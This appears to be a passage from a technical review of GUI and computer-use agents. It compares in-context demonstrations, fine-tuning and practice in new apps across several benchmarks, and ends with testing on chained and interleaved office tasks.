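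Repeating the lead-processing subtask turns the five subtasks into seven: open the list, process five leads and post the summary. The agent then has one subtask per lead. The workflow needs separate copies because UI-Mate's pointer can't move back to an earlier subtask. If the new task instead had only two leads, the agent might process an unqualified lead just to complete the third lead-processing subtask.

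The pilot used the true number of items, which an agent in ordinary use would have to work out. That is easy if the user supplies five names, but much harder if the agent has to read twenty emails and decide which are genuine leads. In the second case, providing the count gives away part of the answer. The report doesn't specify whether the unguided runs also received this number, so some of the benefit may have come from the count rather than the recorded procedure.

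A builder could instead write a single subtask: "For each qualifying lead, add a database entry and create a follow-up event." The completion criterion would be that every qualifying lead has both. This works for any number of leads, but the agent has to keep track of them itself, which is a common point of failure in long tasks. *UI-Mate* proposes training agents to extract the reusable structure of a partly matching demonstration and to recognise what the demonstration leaves out.

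### New websites and subject areas

Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptAgent*, tested whether one or two human demonstrations could help web agents on sites outside their training data. The paper reports gains in task success ranging from 3.36 percentage points, from changing the weights of CogAgent, an open model with 18 billion parameters, to 7.21 points, from adding a demonstration to GPT-4o's input. In-context demonstrations alone added 3.8 to 7.2 points on new sites and subject areas.

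The tests used two benchmarks. Mind2Web contains recordings of people using real websites, and an attempt succeeds only if every step matches the recording. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on three working sites for shopping, classified advertisements and discussion. For GPT-4o, each demonstration was a randomly chosen task, with screenshots, the page's HTML elements and the person's choices. These are the results for the stronger version of the agent, which also had labels drawn on its screenshots:

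| Test | Source of the demonstration | None (%) | Text only (%) | Text and images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, new tasks | Same site | 15.4 | 19.3 | 22.5 |
| Mind2Web, new sites | Same site | 15.9 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Mind2Web, new subject areas | Mostly other sites in the same area | 19.9 | 22.9 | 24.1 |
| VisualWebArena | Same site | 18.0 | 20.9 | 23.2 |

"New" here means absent from Mind2Web's training set, which the team didn't use to train GPT-4o. In both the new-task and new-site tests, the model saw a demonstration from the site it was about to use, so the similar gains of 7.1 and 7.2 points are unsurprising.

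The subject-area test is the only one that mostly requires transfer between sites. It has 694 tasks on 53 sites in two areas, information and services, with one demonstration for each area. The score rose by 4.2 points with the demonstrations. The 95% confidence interval for this gain is about 0 to 8.5 points if the two scores are treated as independent, but it should be narrower because both conditions used the same tasks. The paper didn't test a demonstration from an unrelated area, so part of the gain may come from seeing any worked example.

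Text supplied more than half of the total gain in six of eight comparisons across the two versions of the agent. Adding screenshots raised success by another 1.0 to 3.8 points. Text can therefore convey much of what is useful in a web demonstration, though the text in this test included HTML labels that a screenshot-only agent wouldn't have.

One demonstration helped little with long tasks. On new sites, it raised success on the tasks with the longest action sequences from 0.6% to 2.5%. Using ten demonstrations instead of one added only 2.3 to 2.6 points across the three Mind2Web tests. The paper describes that comparison as covering 30 sampled tasks, too few to measure such small differences.

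The CogAgent experiment used meta-learning, a form of fine-tuning that prepares a model to learn from very few examples. For each training site, the team made a temporary copy of the weights θ and trained it on two tasks. They then tested the copy on two other tasks and used its errors to improve the original weights:

θᵢ = θ − α∇L_practice(θ)

θ ← θ − β Σᵢ ∇L_check(θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the copy trained on site *i*, L measures its errors, and α and β set the size of each change. The second line moves the original weights in the direction that would have made the trained copies do better on the other tasks. After many updates, the team trained the model on two demonstrations from each new site or subject area.

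This agent completed 17.0% of tasks on new sites and 19.7% in new subject areas, compared with 10.1% and 13.3% for an ordinary fine-tuned CogAgent with the same amount of initial training data. But the ordinary model received no demonstrations from the new sites or areas, so the gains could come from meta-learning, the two extra demonstrations, or both. On new tasks from familiar sites, where neither model received extra demonstrations, the meta-learned agent scored only 1.5 percentage points higher. A fair comparison would train the ordinary model on the same two demonstrations.

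The choice of tasks for meta-learning also made a small difference. Taking the practice and check tasks from the same site gave slightly better results on new sites, while taking them from different sites raised success in new subject areas from 18.2% to 20.2%. If that pattern holds, builders should choose tasks that match the kind of transfer the agent will need.

*AdaptAgent* is early work, and its best agents completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues later found a much larger gain from demonstrations with ShowUI-Aloha, which also uses GPT-4o. Their demonstrations were close variants of the test tasks, while *AdaptAgent* used randomly chosen ones, which may explain much of the difference. *SEE* and *CoAdapt-GUI* have since tested agents on unseen applications, but their methods involve further training or practice. There is therefore better evidence that a demonstration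 helps with a similar task in the same program than with a task in a different program.

### What models don't know about software

A related demonstration is most useful if it supplies something the model doesn't already know. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested what models already know in *GUI Knowledge Bench*, using 3,483 questions about 292 applications on six platforms. For questions about reading an interface, they marked the relevant parts of the screenshots so that difficulty finding a small button wouldn't affect the answers.

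The table shows scores for OpenAI's o3, the best model overall, and two small open models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training on GUI tasks.

| Question | o3 (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | UI-TARS-1.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What state is the program or control in? | 83.0 | 53.2 | 49.5 |
| What does this control do? | 84.1 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
| What does the layout mean? | 88.4 | 60.0 | 59.4 |
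| Which screen will follow this action? | 76.6 | 52.6 | 22.8 |
| What type of action caused this change? | 76.0 | 50.6 | 59.1 |
| What were the details of that action? | 60.3 | 44.5 | 43.5 |
| Is the task complete? | 67.6 | 17.0 | 39.8 |
| What is the right order of the steps? | 95.5 | 48.9 | 55.3 |

The order of the stages is one of the parts of a demonstration most likely to apply to another task, but o3 could usually put the steps in order without a demonstration. The questions that tested this gave o3 the steps to sort, which is easier than thinking of them, and didn't cover private software. Still, a recording that conveys only the general order may add little for a strong model. A workflow's completion criteria could be more useful, because models can misjudge whether a task is finished. In one example, o3 and two other leading models judged that an agent had removed the Freeform app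 from a Mac's Dock, although it had removed a different app.

GUI training didn't improve every kind of knowledge. UI-TARS-1.5-7B was better than its base model at judging whether a task was complete but much worse at predicting the next screen. Some of that decline may be due to trouble with the question format, since Shi and colleagues found that the model's reasoning sometimes contradicted its answer and that it overlooked marks on the screenshots.

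The team also looked at OSWorld tasks that UI-TARS-1.5-7B had failed in all 32 attempts. When asked to add a note to a slide, the model kept inserting comments or text boxes instead of opening the Notes pane from the View menu and typing at the bottom of the slide. In another task, it couldn't turn comma-separated text into a table because it never specified the comma as the separator. The model completed these tasks once it received the missing information, so it had lacked a small piece of knowledge about the program. A related recording would help only if it included that menu or setting.

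General plans gave a smaller benefit. On OSWorld, UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 24.8% of tasks without a plan, 27.6% with plans from GPT-4o, 28.2% with human-written plans and 30.8% with plans from o3. GPT-4o and o3 wrote their plans from the instructions alone. A builder who wants to show that a related recording helps should therefore compare it with a plan from a strong model, which takes much less work to produce.

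All the models in this benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably know more about common programs.

### Interfaces that an agent has to try out

*Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatentGUIWorld, a benchmark that tests whether agents can discover information by acting when it isn't in the instruction, the screenshot or the model's general knowledge. The benchmark has three pairs of short tasks, with 150 test episodes per task.

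In the first pair, the agent drags a shape into a matching outline. In the ordinary version, the shape follows the cursor exactly. In the changed version, the pointer stays at the centre of the screen while the view moves, and the shape moves by a hidden multiple *g* of each cursor movement:

movement of the shape = *g* × movement of the cursor

Suppose the outline is 300 pixels to the right and *g* is 0.6. The agent moves the cursor 100 pixels and sees the shape move 60, so it can work out that the remaining 240 pixels need a movement of 240/0.6 = 400. It could also succeed without calculating *g* by repeatedly moving the cursor by the remaining distance, which would reduce the error from 300 pixels to 120, then 48, then 19. Either way, it has to look at the result before it releases the mouse.

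The second pair has ten identical icons, each with a hidden label that appears when the pointer reaches the icon. The changed version again moves the view by an unknown amount. In the third pair, the agent must rotate part of an image into place with a control whose direction and sensitivity vary between episodes. One version uses an inner control and the other an outer ring.

| Task success (%) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | LatentLearner-9B |
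|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag, ordinary movement | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Drag, hidden movement rule | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 41.3 |
| Ten icons, ordinary movement | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Ten icons, hidden movement rule | 56.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Rotation, inner control | 65.3 | 32.7 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Rotation, outer ring | 56.7 | 16.7 | 6.0 | 11.3 |

The three general-purpose models had no trouble revealing the labels of the ten icons when the pointer behaved normally. An agent needs the same kind of exploration when an office program has a toolbar of unfamiliar symbols. Hidden movement rules are much less common in office work, although map viewers, 3D software and verification sliders can behave in similar ways. The low scores therefore don't mean these models would fail in most new applications.

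Among the failures, Lu and colleagues found that agents sometimes combined several actions and committed to a result before seeing what the first action had done, a habit that could matter in other tasks or applications. In the rotation task, for example, a single drag command releases the mouse before the agent gets a new screenshot. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reached the correct position but kept moving and lost it.

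LatentLearner-9B, a small model trained on 24,000 scripted demonstrations of moving, checking and correcting, averaged 50.0% across the six tasks. A version trained and tested with complete clicks and drags, which hide the intermediate screens, averaged 19.6%. The average was 27.6% when the model could make separate movements but its training examples showed only one movement at a time.

A further round of reinforcement learning raised LatentLearner-9B's success on the changed drag task from 41.3% to 92.0%, and on the changed icon task from 40.7% to 75.3%. Success on rotation remained low, at 27.3% and 11.3%. The hidden multiples in the drag and icon tests came from the same ranges as in training, so the results don't show that the agent could discover a different kind of rule.

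These demonstrations taught a method that can carry over to other episodes, which is to make a small movement and check its effect. Copying the 400-pixel movement from one episode would fail in the next because the values differ. However, Lu and colleagues used the demonstrations for training, so it remains unclear whether an agent would learn the same method from one recording in its input.

### Exploring when no recording fits

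An agent without a suitable demonstration can learn about an application by opening menus, reading labels and trying controls, but models don't always do this unprompted. Lu and colleagues added two sentences to GPT-6 Astra's instructions. One told it to explore first, and the other told it that the view would move. In 50 episodes of each changed task, its successes rose from 28 to 41 with the icons and from 1 to 11 with dragging. The experiment doesn't show which sentence helped, but adding both required no training or recording.

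For a new application, a builder can ask the agent to inspect the relevant menus before changing anything. The agent should also take one action per turn while it is unsure how a control behaves. If a single click has no effect, it may need to double-click or right-click. Shi and colleagues found that models often confuse these actions, whereas people tend to try another when the first doesn't work.

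Exploration takes time, and some actions are unsafe to try. Hovering over an icon or opening a settings page is usually harmless, but pressing an unknown button could send an invoice or delete a customer's record. Verma and colleagues warn that agents may therefore need constant human supervision when they explore during training. Using a copy of the application with invented data removes most of the danger. If no copy exists, the harness can require a person's approval before the agent sends, deletes or pays for anything.

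A recording that covers only part of a task can still shorten the search. In the calendar example, the agent can follow the fortnightly recording as far as the repeat options, then search only that menu for "last Friday of the month". If it makes a mistake, it can cancel the form. Once it succeeds, the builder can save the run as a demonstration for the next monthly meeting.

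## Fine-tuning on examples: what it gains, what it costs and how it combines with demonstrations

A developer who has saved many successful runs can fine-tune a model on them instead of showing them to the agent one at a time. Fine-tuning can improve skills that a demonstration barely affects, such as clicking accurately, and the training examples take up no room in the agent's input. The measured gains are often large but tend to shrink when the test software differs from the training software.

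### Training on some apps and testing on others

SEE, the phone dataset by Fan and colleagues, allows a fairly direct comparison of fine-tuning and retrieved examples. They tested a model before and after fine-tuning, each time with and without the examples, on apps not in the training set.

The system generates its training examples without a person having to record them. An exploring agent presses buttons in an app and builds a map of its screens, linked by the actions that lead from one to another. After each action, a model checks whether the new screen fits what the button seemed to do. The system then picks several screens as sub-goals, finds a path between them on the map, and has a language model write a matching instruction. One path runs from choosing a travel destination, through dates and filters, to a particular hotel's page. The training set has 3,237 such sequences, averaging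 14.8 steps, and the test set has 419.

| Qwen3-VL-4B on SEE's test apps | Correct actions (%) | Right type of action (%) | Right element (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, no examples | 62.6 | 93.0 | 60.8 |
| Retrieved examples only | 64.4 | 94.8 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuning only | 77.3 | 97.9 | 69.9 |
| Both | 78.0 | 98.1 | 71.9 |

Fine-tuning added 14.7 points, far too large a gain to be chance. Retrieved examples added 1.8 points before fine-tuning and 0.7 after it. The 0.7-point gain could be chance, because its standard error is roughly 0.8 points on a test set of about 5,400 actions, if the actions are independent.

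The comparison may be less fair to demonstrations than it looks, because Fan and colleagues don't state which apps the retrieved examples came from. If the examples came from the training set, they showed different apps from the one under test, so a small gain is unsurprising. A small gain from examples of the test apps would be much stronger evidence against retrieval.

The agents also seem to have had little need for a procedure. The paper's discussion of failures describes agents that receive a written instruction for each step, such as tapping a group-buy package, so they mainly have to find the right place on the screen. The untuned model chose the right type of action 93.0% of the time, so most of its errors were in details such as where to tap. Demonstrations help least with those details, but training can improve them, and here it raised correct taps from 54.8% to 67.2%.

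Some of the improvement may come from learning patterns specific to the dataset, since one system generated both the training and test sequences. Correct swipes rose from 81.1% to 97.2%, possibly because the model learned the swipe length of about 600 pixels that the exploring agent's prompt recommends. The scoring can also be arbitrary. On one screen with several "Food" entries, the model tapped a sensible one but was marked wrong because the reference used another.

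A test on somebody else's data is therefore more informative. Fan and colleagues also tested models on AndroidControl, a collection of human phone recordings, before and after training on SEE:

| Correct actions on AndroidControl (%) | With an instruction for each step | With only the overall goal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.7 → 79.2 | 60.1 → 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.4 → 91.9 | 60.1 → 65.9 |
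| UI-Genie-3B | 93.8 → 93.8 | 72.9 → 73.7 |
| UI-Genie-7B | 94.3 → 94.1 | 74.2 → 75.7 |

Qwen3-VL-4B gained about half as much as on SEE's own test when it had only the overall goal, and a tenth as much when it had step instructions. The two UI-Genie models, already trained to control phones, gained little or nothing. Training on SEE seems to give a general model some transferable knowledge of how phone apps work, much of which a specialised model already has.

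Fan and colleagues don't report how many whole tasks the tuned model completes in running software.

### Tuned and untuned agents on LearnGUI

Fine-tuned models also lead on LearnGUI. Liu and colleagues tuned their two 7-billion-parameter models on the 26,184 recorded steps in the benchmark's training tasks. They used LoRA with a rank of 64, left the image encoder unchanged, and went through the data once.

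| Agent | Fine-tuning on the recordings | Demonstrations | Step accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | Three | 57.7 |
| SPHINX-GUI | On AMEX, LearnGUI's source | None | 67.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | On LearnGUI | None | 71.8 |
| UI-TARS-7B | On LearnGUI | None | 77.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B | On LearnGUI | One | 82.8 |

The 20-point gap between Gemini and UI-TARS-7B combines the effects of the base model, its earlier GUI training and the tuning on LearnGUI, so it doesn't measure the advantage of training over demonstrations. UI-TARS-7B was already a specialised GUI model before this team tuned it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro is a general model that had trouble with pixel coordinates. To isolate the effect of tuning on LearnGUI, the team would have had to test the same 7-billion-parameter models before tuning, and they report no such scores.

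The ranking also changes on live tasks. Liu and colleagues list task success on AndroidWorld as 22.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro without demonstrations and 18.1% for the fine-tuned UI-TARS-7B, although Gemini's step accuracy on LearnGUI was 58 points lower. The two tests used different apps, and in the live test Gemini also received the accessibility tree, which makes it easier to identify a button without estimating its position. Even so, a model can evidently become very good at reproducing the actions in one set of recordings and still be poor at finishing tasks elsewhere.

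The comparison between the last two rows of the table is sounder, because only the demonstration changes. Adding one raised the tuned model's accuracy by 5.3 points, with the largest gains in the apps where the model was weakest. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 84.0% in the to-do app, from 68.1% to 79.9% in Gmail and from 70.6% to 79.4% in CityMapper. In Signal, the model's best app, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.3%. This pattern makes sense if training supplies general skill and a demonstration fills gaps in knowledge of a particular app. The preprint's description of the training doesn't specify whether the inputs included demonstrations, so some of the 5.3-point gain may depend on having trained with them.

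### What broad training did for UI-Mate

Most commercial agents have had much broader training than the models above, on many applications and with reinforcement learning after imitation. *UI-Mate* measures the combined effect by comparing its agents with the open models they started from:

| Task success without demonstrations | Base model (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
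| OSWorld-Verified, 27B | 52.5 | 77.0 | 24.5 |
| WindowsAgentArena, 27B | 47.1 | 66.2 | 19.1 |
| WindowsAgentArena, 9B | 37.5 | 61.7 | 24.2 |
| OSWorkerBench, 27B | 23.3 | 41.0 | 17.7 |
| OSWorkerBench, 9B | 5.1 | 34.0 | 29.0 |

These are whole tasks in running software, and the gains are large for both model sizes, so training can greatly improve a model's general ability to use a computer. Nearly all of the gain on OSWorkerBench probably comes from training, but the 27-billion-parameter agent also kept its earlier reasoning in its input throughout a run, while the base model used its usual settings. In the team's tests, keeping earlier reasoning during evaluation added 2.3 to 3.4 points by itself.

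The gains are much weaker evidence of how the model would perform on unfamiliar software. The training instructions came partly from AgentNet and ScaleCUA, two public collections of everyday computer tasks. The team converted some of them between platforms, for example by replacing an Ubuntu program with a Windows equivalent. They also used application documentation to list what each program can do, then generated tasks for operations that the data lacked. Training data meant to cover as many common functions as possible will almost certainly cover many of the functions in the tests. *UI-Mate* apparently doesn't report a check for overlap between its training and test applications.

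WindowsAgentArena isn't a new platform for this agent either, because the team's system for generating training runs also supported Windows. OSWorkerBench uses mock versions of office applications, which the agent could not have seen in public recordings. But the same team built the benchmark and the training tasks, and borrowed from an earlier project, CUA-Gym, for both. An in-house tool built independently of this team would be a harder test.

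The data's coverage mattered more than its quantity. When the team shifted training towards abilities that were scarce in the data, success on tasks spanning several applications rose by 15.5 points, although they describe this evidence as correlational. More elaborate training methods, such as giving extra weight to the decisive steps of a run, mostly sped up learning and didn't consistently raise the final score. A company that trains an agent on its own software should therefore probably record unusual procedures before collecting more examples of common ones.

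On OSWorkerBench, giving the trained agent a demonstration of the same task raised its success rate by 18.2 points on the 33-task subset. The training itself had raised the rate by 17.7 points on the full benchmark. These gains are similar, but they were measured on different sets of tasks, so they don't show that the methods are equally effective. Training also helps with tasks that nobody has recorded.

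### Why the gains shrink on unfamiliar software

Researchers found early on that more training data helps much less outside the training domain. In *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) introduced AndroidControl, a dataset of 15,283 human demonstrations in 833 apps, and fine-tuned models on increasing amounts of it. On tasks like those in the training data, the fine-tuned models beat models that only had examples in their input, and they improved fast enough that reliable performance seemed achievable with more demonstrations. On less familiar tasks and apps, accuracy rose much more slowly. The paper concludes that more data alone may not be enough to make agents reliable there, especially when they receive only an overall goal.

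A slower rate of improvement greatly increases the amount of data needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of the data adds 4 points on familiar apps but only 1 point on new ones. Gaining 12 points then takes three doublings, or 8 times as much data, on familiar apps, and 12 doublings, or 4,096 times as much, on new ones.

An agent trained by imitation can also fail to learn an action that it needs in new software. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025) fine-tunes a phone agent on AndroidControl, then trains it by reinforcement learning in AndroidWorld, where almost all the apps are new to it. Long presses make up only 0.2% of the actions in AndroidControl, but AndroidWorld's tasks regularly involve them, for example to clear a text field. Practising in the live apps gives the agent a chance to discover that it needs the long press, while more recordings with the same mix of actions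 would do little to teach this. AndroidControl's instructions are also wordier than AndroidWorld's short commands.

Reinforcement learning has improved agents greatly since 2024, but it still helps less in apps they haven't trained on. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, practice on the training apps improved performance about three times as much on new versions of known tasks as on new apps. *Succeed or Learn Slowly*, like MobileRL, trains and tests its agent in AndroidWorld, so its final score doesn't measure performance in apps the agent has never used. An agent can now practise in the new app itself, if the builder can provide a safe copy.

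### Training an agent to follow demonstrations

Fine-tuning can also teach an agent to make better use of demonstrations. UI-Mate's DemoCUA does this through imitation training, adding the relevant part of a demonstrated workflow to each example's input.

The obvious danger is that the model learns to copy. If every workflow in training matches the screen, copying the next listed step gives the right answer without any need to look. The model would then fail the first time a menu moved. *UI-Mate* therefore trains on three kinds of example, which the calendar task can illustrate:

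- The workflow says to choose "Custom" from the repeat options, and the options are open. The correct response is to choose "Custom".
- The workflow says to click "Create", but a notice about a new feature covers the button. The correct response is to close the notice.
- The workflow is about exporting expenses, while the user wants a calendar event. The correct response is to ignore the workflow and open the event form.

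Most of the examples match, because a model that saw too many useless workflows might learn to ignore them all. The report gives no exact proportions.

The team also hid part of each workflow during training. They gave the model the key actions but not the small ones in between, such as clicking a field before typing, scrolling, or dismissing a pop-up. The model still had to produce the full sequence, inferring the missing actions from the screenshot. At run time, the agent gets the complete list of steps. The team found that this worked better than hiding some of them, and it avoids a call to the model that would select the key actions.

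To create the examples, the team ran agents with demonstrations on altered versions of AgentNet tasks, then scored the runs. One model judged whether the whole task and each subtask were complete. A simple formula measured whether the agent had followed the demonstrated order:

order score = length of the longest common subsequence / number of subtasks

A common subsequence is a set of subtasks that appear in the same order in both lists, not necessarily next to each other. If the demonstration goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the agent goes 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, the longest common subsequence has four subtasks (such as 1, 2, 4, 5), so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The team repaired runs with minor faults, such as a missing report that a subtask was complete, and kept those that met its thresholds.

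The training plan is sensible, but *UI-Mate* has no version trained only on matching workflows, so a builder can't tell how many mismatched examples are needed.

Other researchers train different parts of the system. AdaptAgent uses meta-learning to prepare the acting model to learn from a few examples, while RAG-GUI trains only the model that writes advice for the acting model.

### Practising in the new app

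CoAdapt-GUI, by Guo and colleagues, uses an agent's attempts in an unseen app to improve the agent's weights and written guidance together. The results are relevant to demonstrations because the guidance contains much of what a good recorded demonstration would provide.

Each piece of guidance has four parts: when it applies, the procedure, likely failures, and how to check the result. For example, one entry might apply to requests for a repeating calendar event. Its procedure would be to set the repeat rule before saving, the likely failure would be saving too early and creating a single event, and the check would be that the saved event shows the rule. Before guidance from one app is used in another, a program rejects any entry that includes app names, button labels, coordinates or details of a particular task. The 12 training apps produced 60 usable entries.

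In a new app, the agent attempts practice tasks with different versions of the guidance. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, compares successful and failed attempts and proposes a revision. The system tests each revision in later attempts and keeps ratings of the competing versions, similar to chess ratings. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning updates a small LoRA adapter on the acting model. It compares only attempts at the same task with the same guidance, because otherwise the model could be rewarded for an improvement that came from better guidance.

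Better guidance can also make the reinforcement learning possible. In one Chrome example, every attempt in the first 11 rounds received a reward of zero. In round 12, four attempts with revised guidance averaged 0.25, which gave the agent some success to learn from.

The team tested five arrangements in two settings. In the first, the agent practised some tasks in five new apps and then faced the same types of task with different details. In the second, it faced types of task it hadn't practised. Some of the apps in the second setting came from Google Play categories that also appeared among the training apps, such as calendars and expense trackers, and the others came from new categories, such as maps and recipes.

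| Task success (%) | Practised task types | New task types, familiar category | New task types, new category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.1 | 47.2 | 29.4 |
| Guidance from other apps | 28.8 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
| Tuning through practice | 37.5 | 53.7 | 25.5 |
| Guidance revised through practice | 35.0 | 63.9 | 31.4 |
| Revised guidance and tuning | 45.0 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Fine-tuning alone added 10.4 points when the test repeated the types of task the agent had practised. On new types of task, it did no better than the guidance the agent already had, and in the new categories the tuned agent scored below the unadapted one. The agent may have learned how to do particular tasks rather than how the app works in general. But the two settings also used different base models and amounts of practice, so the difference in results can't be attributed to task type alone.

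Revised guidance did better on new types of task, and the combination scored highest in all three columns, so tuning and guidance seem to add something to each other. The size of the effect is uncertain because the three columns have only 48, 54 and 51 test episodes. Even the combination's 10-point lead over revised guidance in the first column amounts to about five tasks. Half of that column's episodes also come from a single recipe app, and its scores for no adaptation and for tuning alone come from the earlier paper by Gu and colleagues.

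The difference between app categories is the more important result for someone with unusual software. The full method gained 23.2 points in familiar categories but only 4.9 in new ones, which is well within the range of chance for so few tasks. Agents in the new categories started with no guidance, because the system passes it only between apps of the same category. They had to discover the procedures through practice, and mostly failed. A human recording could provide the initial guidance, but Guo and colleagues don't test this.

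*MobileForge* likewise adapts phone agents without human annotation. That removes the work of recording and labelling, but the builder still has to provide an app in which mistakes are harmless. SEE's exploring agent, for instance, reached a bank-card withdrawal in the video app Douyin, which is useful coverage for a training set but risky to explore with a real account.

### What each method costs

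Published systems give a rough idea of what each method needs:

| | Demonstration in the input | Imitation training | Practice in the new app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | One checked recording for each kind of task | 26,184 steps for LearnGUI, about 47,000 for SEE | Up to 160 scored attempts per app for CoAdapt-GUI |
| Computing before use | A model describes the recording once | One pass over the data on eight L40S GPUs for LearnGUI | 9–10 hours on an H200 GPU per app for CoAdapt-GUI |
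| Extra input per step | About 600 tokens in LearnAct | None | None for new weights, some for written guidance |
| After a redesign | Correct the text or record again | Collect new examples and retrain | Practise again in the new version |
| Access to weights | Unnecessary | Necessary, unless a vendor offers training | Necessary for tuning, but not for guidance |

Training a LoRA addition takes ten GPU-hours per app, which a small company can afford, and 13 apps would take about 130. Staff time will usually cost more than computing, especially for building a resettable copy of the app and a reliable verifier. *UI-Mate* found that its 9-billion-parameter model was more sensitive than the 27-billion-parameter one to faulty verifiers, which could teach it to stop before finishing a task. A company that trains a small model to save money may therefore have to spend more on checking.

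*GUI-WEdit and GUI-SkillEvo* (2026) tries to reduce computation further. It edits a small fraction of the weights in a 4-billion-parameter agent without backpropagation, the calculation that normally determines how training changes each weight. For a 2-billion-parameter agent, it leaves the weights unchanged and revises a set of written skills. Because the two methods are applied to different models, comparing their scores wouldn't show which method is better.

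The cost of the extra input for a demonstration matters mainly in long tasks. Suppose input costs $1 per million tokens and preparing a fine-tuned model costs $1,000 (both figures are invented). A short phone task with 600 extra tokens in each of 14 steps uses 8,400 more tokens, which cost less than a cent, so fine-tuning would take about 119,000 runs to recover its cost. A long office task with 5,000 extra tokens in each of 200 steps uses a million more, so fine-tuning would break even after only 1,000 runs. Reusing already processed input would raise both numbers. The comparison holds only if the two methods work equally well, which a builder would have to test.

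Fine-tuning has another advantage if it makes a small model good enough to replace a large one, because a small model can run on the user's own computer and screenshots of customer records never have to leave it. The 9-billion-parameter UI-Mate takes up roughly 7 GB when compressed and runs on a single Mac, at 10 to 20 seconds per step. The 27-billion-parameter version takes 2 to 5 seconds but needs a machine with eight GPUs. Without fine-tuning, a demonstration might not make a model as small as the 9-billion-parameter one useful, since Qwen3.5-9B, the base model for the smaller UI-Mate, completed only about 5% of OSWorkerBench's tasks.

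Demonstrations are easier to keep up to date than a fine-tuned model. If a calendar program renames "Custom" to "Advanced", a person can correct one line of a written workflow. A model trained on the old label may adapt by looking at the screen, or it may keep searching for "Custom". Retraining it requires examples of the changed screens. SEE's method could generate these automatically, but an independent check by another model marked 9–11% of the links in its maps as wrong, even after the system had reviewed them.

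Switching to a better base model also means training again, because a LoRA addition works only with the weights it was trained for. Written demonstrations can be reused with the new model. A newer base model can also outperform an older one that has been tuned. On LearnGUI's live tasks, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B completed 47.6% with neither tuning on LearnGUI nor demonstrations, compared with 32.8% for the tuned UI-TARS-7B with a demonstration.

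Training can also unintentionally change an agent's behaviour in other applications. After training on SEE, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy at choosing the right element on AndroidControl, when given step instructions, fell from 85.5% to 84.2%. A builder can check for such changes by rerunning the agent's existing tasks after each round of tuning, or avoid them by loading each LoRA file only in the application it was trained for.

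## Testing on long and interleaved work

Most benchmarks give an agent one instruction and a freshly prepared computer. In office work, though, a user asks for one thing after another, the job changes halfway through because of an email, and a figure from one program is needed in another much later. An agent that does well on separate tasks can fail under these conditions, and a demonstration recorded under simpler conditions may not help.

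### Why tests of single tasks miss failures

In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) joined existing OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks and kept the original checkers. They left out combinations in which one task would break the next, for example by closing a program it needs. In one version of the test, the agent received all the instructions at once, and in the other it received each one after finishing the previous task. Both versions allowed 75 steps per task on average.

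GPT-5.5, the best of the four models, completed 15% of the chains when given all the instructions at once and 31% when given them one at a time. It scores 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, where the tasks are separate. At that rate it would complete about half of the chains, if tasks succeeded independently and the three chain lengths were equally common. Within the chains, it completed only 49% of individual tasks with all the instructions at once and 63% with one at a time. With those rates, the same calculation gives about 14% and 27% of chains completed, close to the actual results. The shortfall therefore seems to come from individual tasks becoming harder when they are part of a chain. The comparison is rough because the chains use only 189 of OSWorld's tasks and the 78.7% comes from a different set-up.

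A language model sorted 320 of the failed runs by cause. In 60% of them, the agent produced roughly the right file or output but got a value or format wrong. When the agent received instructions one at a time, 15% of failures involved taking at most one action on a later task before declaring it done, compared with 1% when it had all the instructions from the start. Tests of separate tasks can't reveal this failure because they have no later tasks.

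Part of the difference between 31% and 15% may come from when the checker ran. With one instruction at a time, it ran right after each task, so the score didn't fall if a later task damaged earlier work. With all the instructions at once, it ran only at the end.

### Successive instructions from a user

In *RealWebAssist*, Ye, Shi and colleagues recorded how people direct an assistant without a script. Ten participants each spent 40 minutes telling an experimenter aloud what to do on real websites, with open-ended goals such as buying an outfit for a formal event. The benchmark has 1,885 instructions in 107 tasks on 66 websites. The participants compared options, changed their minds and referred back to earlier pages. An assistant can follow an instruction to go back and select the product "to the right" only if it remembers which product the user meant.

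The scoring is offline, so the agent only has to click the right place on each recorded page. The best system used OpenAI's o3 to rewrite each instruction and a smaller model, GTA-1, to find the place to click. It got 76.7% of steps right but only 14.0% of whole tasks (15 of 107). The human operator got 93.4% of tasks right. Misunderstood instructions caused 56.7% of the system's errors, and clicks in the wrong place caused the rest. In one case, the user had opened two search results in new tabs and asked to see the first one they had just opened, but o3 chose the first result on the search page. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

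Some users also taught the assistant a routine. One explained step by step how to pick flight dates, then later gave a single short instruction for picking hotel dates. An agent that remembered the flight booking would in effect have a demonstration. But the rewriting models received text descriptions of only the past ten steps, so a routine from an earlier task would often have been missing from their input.

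Fine-tuning didn't solve the problem either. Ye and colleagues trained GTA-1 on nine participants' instructions and tested it on the tenth's, repeating this with different splits. Its step accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.3%, but it didn't complete more tasks, and GTA-1 combined with o3 didn't improve. Nine people's instructions are a small training set, so this is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

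### Activities that users interrupt and resume

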